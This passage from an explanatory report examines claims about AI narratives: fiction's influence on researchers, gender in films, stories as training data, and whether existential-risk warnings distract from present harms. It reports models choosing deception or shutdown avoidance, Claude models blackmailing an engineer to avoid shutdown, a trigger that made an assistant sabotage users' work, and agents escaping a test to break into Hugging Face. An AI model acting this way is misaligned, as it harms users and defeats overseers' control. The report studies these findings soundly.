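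The study was a pilot, and Dillon called for further research to test the six categories. People may credit a favourite book with a choice they would have made anyway. Without a comparison group, the study also can't show whether science fiction matters more in AI than in other fields, such as chemistry. The interviews were not designed to test the 2018 team's claim that research money follows the most prominent stories. That would require a study of grant decisions. The nearest evidence is Richardson and Mahnič's complaint to the Lords, which was about exaggeration by scientists rather than novelists.

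Archives can be used to check individual researchers' recollections. In *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, Wiscomb (2021) used the papers of Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, to argue that literature influenced his life and work. This independently supports the idea that reading can matter to an AI researcher, but Simon was an unusually wide-ranging scholar, so he may not be typical.

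### AI scientists on screen

Scholars of AI also complain that hardly anyone tells stories about some kinds of AI, such as the software that helps to run farms and postal systems. In 2023, Cave, Dihal and colleagues measured another gap in *Who Makes AI?*, the shortage of women among AI scientists in films. Of 1,413 high-earning or prize-winning films from 1920 to 2020, 142 featured AI. Of these, 86 showed or mentioned at least one creator of AI, for a total of 116 creators, including some companies, robots and aliens.

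Only nine of the 116 creators were female: seven women, an alien and an emoji. The earliest was Frau Farbissina in the comedy *Austin Powers* (1997). That 8% share was well below the 22% of women in the real AI workforce. The researchers classed 38 of the creators as geniuses, 37 of them male. They argued that this image may put women off a career in AI, because earlier studies had found that women are less interested in fields that emphasise brilliance.

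The 2018 report lacked a count like this one, which firmly establishes that popular films show AI as a male profession. The effect on careers is less certain, because Cave and colleagues relied on other studies instead of measuring it. In one of these, 63% of women working in science and technology called Dana Scully, the scientist in *The X-Files*, a role model. But 21st Century Fox, the company behind the series, co-published that study, and a woman can admire Scully without having chosen her career because of her. Screenwriters may also be copying an industry in which most scientists are men. Even if films do keep women out of AI, it would take further evidence to show that this changes which problems the field works on.

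### Stories as training data

Stories can now influence AI through its training data, even if nobody believes them, a route that the 2018 report did not describe. Developers first train language models on huge collections of text, which include novels, film summaries, news and research papers about AI. In this stage, called pretraining, a model learns to predict how a text continues. Developers then train it further to act as a helpful assistant. If the AI characters in the text are often treacherous, the model may learn to predict that an AI will act treacherously, and do so itself when it plays that role.

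Dillon came close to this idea in the University of Cambridge feature, where she asked, "Who is telling AI its narratives?" She was mainly concerned with prejudice, and mentioned the racist and sexist tweets a Microsoft chatbot posted in 2016. AI companies and safety researchers, rather than the project, have since run the experiments on treacherous AI.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a fairly small language model from scratch, changing only the material about AI. One version learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers used a list of terms to filter out most discussion of AI, along with fictional villains such as HAL. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. The team then gave each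 model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions and asked it to choose one. The "misaligned" action was one that developers would not want, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices in scenarios matching the added documents | Misaligned choices in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
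| Documents about AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI affected the models' choices, and good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones. The extra documents about bad behaviour made no difference in scenarios they did not cover. All four models then received the same further training as assistants. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model with extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggested that a model which has seen more bad behaviour may be easier to correct later, though they found that some other ways of adding such text did lasting harm.

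This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than anything available on human audiences, because the researchers controlled each model's training data. But it does not isolate the effect of fiction, because the filter removed news and technical writing as well as stories, and the added documents included imitation research papers and textbook chapters alongside science fiction. The result therefore supports a claim about AI narratives in the project's broad sense rather than one about Terminator films. The researchers also tested how the models chose between written answers, not how they acted in the world.

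In earlier tests, the AI company Anthropic's Claude models had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that safety training had consisted mostly of chat and had not prepared the models to act on their own with software tools. In an unfamiliar situation, a model apparently treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

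The researchers then trained models on new stories about AI systems that behaved well. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described difficult conversations with users. Training on stories alone significantly reduced misbehaviour in the tests. Training on a larger set that combined stories with documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefits of training on constitutional documents persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

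Kutasov and colleagues wrote that Claude had "most likely" learned its bad expectations from science fiction, but they did not test this by removing science fiction from the training data. Good stories could help even if science fiction was not the cause. Anthropic publicly blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil", which covers more than the science fiction named in Ars Technica's headline, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). Stories were not the only effective treatment, since a small set of conversations in which Claude advised users on ethical dilemmas brought misbehaviour in the tests close to zero.

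These findings give the project's call for different stories a new purpose, but they also make it less dependent on writers and film studios. A developer who dislikes the AI characters in the training data can generate millions of better ones. The characters may not need to be machines. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that models trained on 6,000 stories about human characters picked up some of the characters' traits when acting as AI assistants. In one experiment, the assistant learned to sabotage its work for users, but only when a particular trigger appeared in the conversation. This does not show that ordinary novels have such an effect, because training on a few thousand stories in concentrated form is very different from scattering them through a vast pretraining collection. The paper also suggests that good behaviour may influence an assistant less when the character showing it is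 less like an assistant.

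## Existential risk: whether stories of machine takeover distract from present harms

Stories about AI might also do harm simply by taking up attention. The 2018 team raised this possibility in a few sentences. It became the most disputed part of the argument after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and prominent researchers began to warn that AI could wipe out humanity.

### The Centre's position

In the Royal Society report, the team warned that "an over-emphasis on implausible AI and humanoid robotics" could overshadow existing problems such as bias. The team also placed many AI stories "decades if not centuries" from reality, and left open whether human-like AI was possible at all. The passage does not mention existential risk, though a reader could easily infer that the team thought a machine takeover too remote to worry about.

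The team also left out a well-known warning. To illustrate extreme hopes for AI, it quoted a 2014 newspaper article in which Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote that creating AI "would be the biggest event in human history". In the next sentence, they added that it might also be the last, unless people learned to avoid the risks. The team had a reason to omit that sentence, since it was discussing hopes, but it used a warning about AI as an example of optimism.

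Cave addressed long-term risk directly in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), written with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They described two communities of researchers, one working on immediate problems such as privacy and bias, the other on the less certain risks of AI with broad superhuman abilities. They called the perceived gap between the two a mistake. They argued that policies and collaborations chosen now could affect what happens much later, so people who worry about the distant future have good reason to study the present. People who work on present harms could in turn use the other community's forecasts and contingency plans.

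The project's leader argued for working on both existential risk and present harms, so anyone who cites the project as a reason to stop work on existential risk has to explain why he did. But these statements all predate ChatGPT and are a poor guide to what Cave or Dihal would say about current systems.

### The story of a race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had already examined a different AI narrative in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They warned that talk of a race between companies or countries could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and could make conflict more likely. They accepted that the talk partly reflected real competition, such as China's ambition to lead the world in AI. They were concerned that a story could help cause a disaster, which is almost the reverse of the worry that stories exaggerate the danger.

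In a later project with the Centre, Daniel Stone analysed the metaphors in more than 300,000 words of political language about AI from the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, many of them spoken in committee meetings (Stone 2024, *International AI Narratives Research*). Industry speakers consistently described AI development as a race. Campaigners and academics often used war metaphors, along with many others. Stone argues that war language frightens people without giving them a believable enemy, so they settle on a foreign state and then want their own country's companies to win.

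Stone's explanation of how warnings about AI could end up helping the companies that build it is ingenious, but his material is speeches and social media comments, which show who uses a metaphor but not how it affects listeners. For evidence of that effect, he relies partly on a Stanford experiment in which people who read about crime as a beast favoured more policing, while those who read about it as a virus favoured social reform. In the experiment on AI by Hou and colleagues, changing the wording made little or no difference to opinions.

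Ó hÉigeartaigh has since worked with journalists and researchers on how technology companies promoted the idea of an AI race with China. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the companies promoted it in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used the idea in an essay opposing AI safety regulation. Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) published a collection of essays against the race framing in June. The companies' campaign is a clearer case of an AI narrative reaching lawmakers than anything involving the Terminator, although the story's effect is hard to separate from that of the companies' other lobbying.

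### The case for the distraction claim

In May 2023, AI scientists and company executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Nature* responded with an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) recounts the editors' argument that doomsday talk feeds competition between nations, weakens calls for regulation and lets a narrow group of executives dominate the debate. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru suspected that the warnings were a diversion by people who were themselves investing heavily in AI.

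The usual explanation for this distraction is a "finite pool of worry", a term from research on attitudes to climate change. If people can worry only so much, more worry about one danger leaves less for the others. A voter may well manage to worry about both bias and extinction, but a parliament has a fixed number of sitting days and a foundation has a fixed budget, so they have to choose what to work on. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make the stronger claim that any resources spent on one possible future inevitably come from another future or from a present problem.

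The claim is therefore most convincing when it concerns institutions. Present harms are certain, and many of the people who suffer them have little influence. Extinction is uncertain, but it would be such a large loss that it can outweigh everything else once it is on the agenda, and it makes a better story. One scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that vivid thought experiments make the subject easy to talk about, which does not mean the greatest risk lies there. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, add that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and chips, so humanity would have many chances to intervene. If they are right, attention to extinction now has a downside and does little to make people safer.

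Critics of existential risk sometimes also make the much weaker argument that it is science fiction. Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* was about nuclear war, which was also a real danger. A film can get the mechanism wrong, for example by giving the machine a body and a desire for revenge, and still be about something that could happen. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, takes its title from a basic rule of risk management, that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. This rule justifies looking into the risk, but it does not settle how much money or time to spend on it.

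Commercial motives do not separate the two sides. Volunteers who collected signatures for the 2023 statement wrote in TIME that most signatories were academics who did not work for industry. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the Noema essay on the "illusion" of existential risk, is a vice president at Google, and Nick Clegg made a similar case as an executive at Meta. The distraction claim is also an AI narrative by the project's broad definition. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares the stories told by people who fear extinction, people who want faster progress and critics of the industry, and argues that such stories can narrow the options policymakers consider.

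### Three experiments on worry

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about AI's catastrophic risks distracts people from its present harms. They recruited 10,800 participants through an online platform: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group saw five headlines with short opening texts about catastrophic risks, a second saw five about immediate harms, a third saw five about benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ only in content.

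In the first study, participants rated how capable AI was of causing existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how serious it would be, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In June they asked the original question and both new ones. The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines. The P values are adjusted for the large number of hypotheses tested, and by convention a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

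| Belief | Study | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| AI can cause existential risks | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI can cause existential risks | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI can cause immediate harms | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
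| AI can cause immediate harms | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate harms are likely | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Immediate harms are likely | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines increased people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not reduce people's belief that AI could cause immediate harm, and in February they increased it. In June, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones regardless of which headlines they had read.

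The only result that supports the distraction argument is the May finding on impact, which narrowly misses the conventional threshold for statistical significance. The larger June study did not reproduce it. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a drop as large as the one in May looks unlikely, but a small one remains possible. Hoes made a more careful claim than the paper's title when she told the University of Zurich that debate about long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

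The experiments also tested only brief exposure to a single set of headlines. By 2024 many participants had probably already seen warnings about extinction, so the experiments measured the effect of one more reminder rather than of years of films and news. The ratings also don't show what people prioritize, since a person can consider biased algorithms very harmful and still give all their time or donations to something else. The first two studies included questions about a petition for responsible AI, but the article's test of distraction relies on the ratings.

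Other evidence counts against the idea that people have a fixed pool of worry. The Ada Lovelace Institute recorded a rise in British concern about AI in welfare assessments during the years when warnings about extinction became prominent. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for organisations that want more public engagement with AI, argue that such warnings have failed to mobilise people. In their view, people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot see themselves in the story. Messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern. If so, warnings about extinction are unlikely to draw much public attention away from present harms.

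### Money and legislators' time

Hoes and Gilardi did not study funders or politicians, whose time and money are more firmly limited. Swoboda and colleagues took a philosophical approach to this side of the dispute, breaking the distraction claim into four supposed effects of talk about existential risk: it increases hype and investment, it lets executives dominate policy debates, it helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and it leads politicians to write laws for future AI. For each effect, they asked whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

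They found most of the claim unsupported. For example, investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT was the simpler explanation for both the investment and the warnings. Executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have long dominated policy debates, usually by playing down risks. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

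One of the seven philosophers works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Some of the examples are also weaker evidence than they seem. A vetoed bill still takes up the time of the people who draft, debate and amend it, and critics say that time is scarce. Continued attention to current harms doesn't show how much attention they would have received without the extinction debate. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased text from training data could reduce present harms without helping to prevent a takeover.

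Both sides cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Swoboda and colleagues say it paid attention to present harms because it covered bias, fraud and job losses. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* grants that the order mentioned civil rights and labour, but objects that its most forceful provisions dealt with other matters. Counting the topics covered therefore cannot settle the disagreement, because an order can mention discrimination while requiring little of anyone.

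Evidence from the US Senate supports part of the critics' case. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed the themes of a subcommittee's hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024 and found that participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Critics are right to worry about who defines the problem at such hearings. But the industry might have dominated hearings on privacy as well, and the analysis does not measure how much time senators would otherwise have spent on other harms.

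The funding evidence also doesn't show that concern about existential risk draws resources away from present harms. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) points out that Open Philanthropy has put $336 million into AI safety research. Critics can fairly call that a lot of money for one view of the future, but it might not otherwise have gone to research on biased algorithms. Open Philanthropy also funds global health, and might have bought malaria nets instead. A better test would track grants and hearing time for both kinds of risk over several years, and check whether either kind received less when the other received more.

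### How remote is a takeover?

Spending to prevent an AI takeover is easiest to call a distraction if a takeover is far off or impossible. Bareis and colleagues challenged the plausibility of takeover scenarios in a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, drawn from two databases in September 2024. Many papers treated success at games and benchmarks as a sign of general intelligence, or assumed that machines would become conscious. Others put precise probabilities on events nobody knows how to predict. Almost none discussed the chips, money and political conditions that advanced AI would need. Bareis and colleagues concluded that the scenarios were closer to speculative "wishful worries" than to plausible futures that policymakers should prioritise.

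Bareis and colleagues' complaints about weak papers are fair, but a poor argument for a danger does not show that there is no danger. The standard argument, for example, which Swoboda and colleagues also describe, does not require AI to be conscious. A system with a badly chosen goal may resist being switched off because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. Bareis and colleagues also noted that much of the debate takes place outside peer-reviewed journals, so their sample may have missed better arguments. They named Andreessen among the people whose ties to government moved existential risk to the centre of US policy, although he has argued against AI safety regulation.

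The 2018 team's phrase "decades if not centuries" has aged badly. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 OpenAI agents joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 during what was supposed to be an isolated test of hacking skills. Developers had lost control of machines that then harmed an outside organisation, though the incident was nothing like the uprising in *R.U.R.* Because it was also a present harm, it is hard to assign to either side of the dispute.

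Forecast timelines have shortened too. Several papers in the review by Bareis and colleagues cite a survey in which experts on average gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061. In the Lords debate on superintelligence in January 2026, the British government cited experts who thought artificial general intelligence could arrive as early as 2030. In November, the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of a "minimal" version before 2028 at over 50%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). These forecasts use different definitions, and none is a forecast of extinction. A laboratory's co-founder may also tend to be optimistic about its work. Still, policymakers could no longer dismiss highly capable AI as a matter for later generations.

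In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). The poll did not measure how likely people thought this was or what they would give up to prevent it, so the result is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that immediate harms seem more likely. But because concern about survival is now common, a politician who responds to it is not necessarily confusing films with reality.

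The parts of the 2018 argument that depended on AI being weak are now hard to defend. The team's claims that fears of powerful machines were false, and that rules for them wasted legislators' time, were reasonable only while such machines were a distant prospect. The other parts still apply, because money and parliamentary time are limited however capable AI becomes, and biased decisions do not become less harmful because a worse danger has appeared. More capable systems may even make biased decisions more common, if governments and companies hand over more decisions to them.

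The team's criticism of depicting AI as humanoid robots has held up best. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were software, and a picture of the Terminator would not have helped anyone anticipate them.
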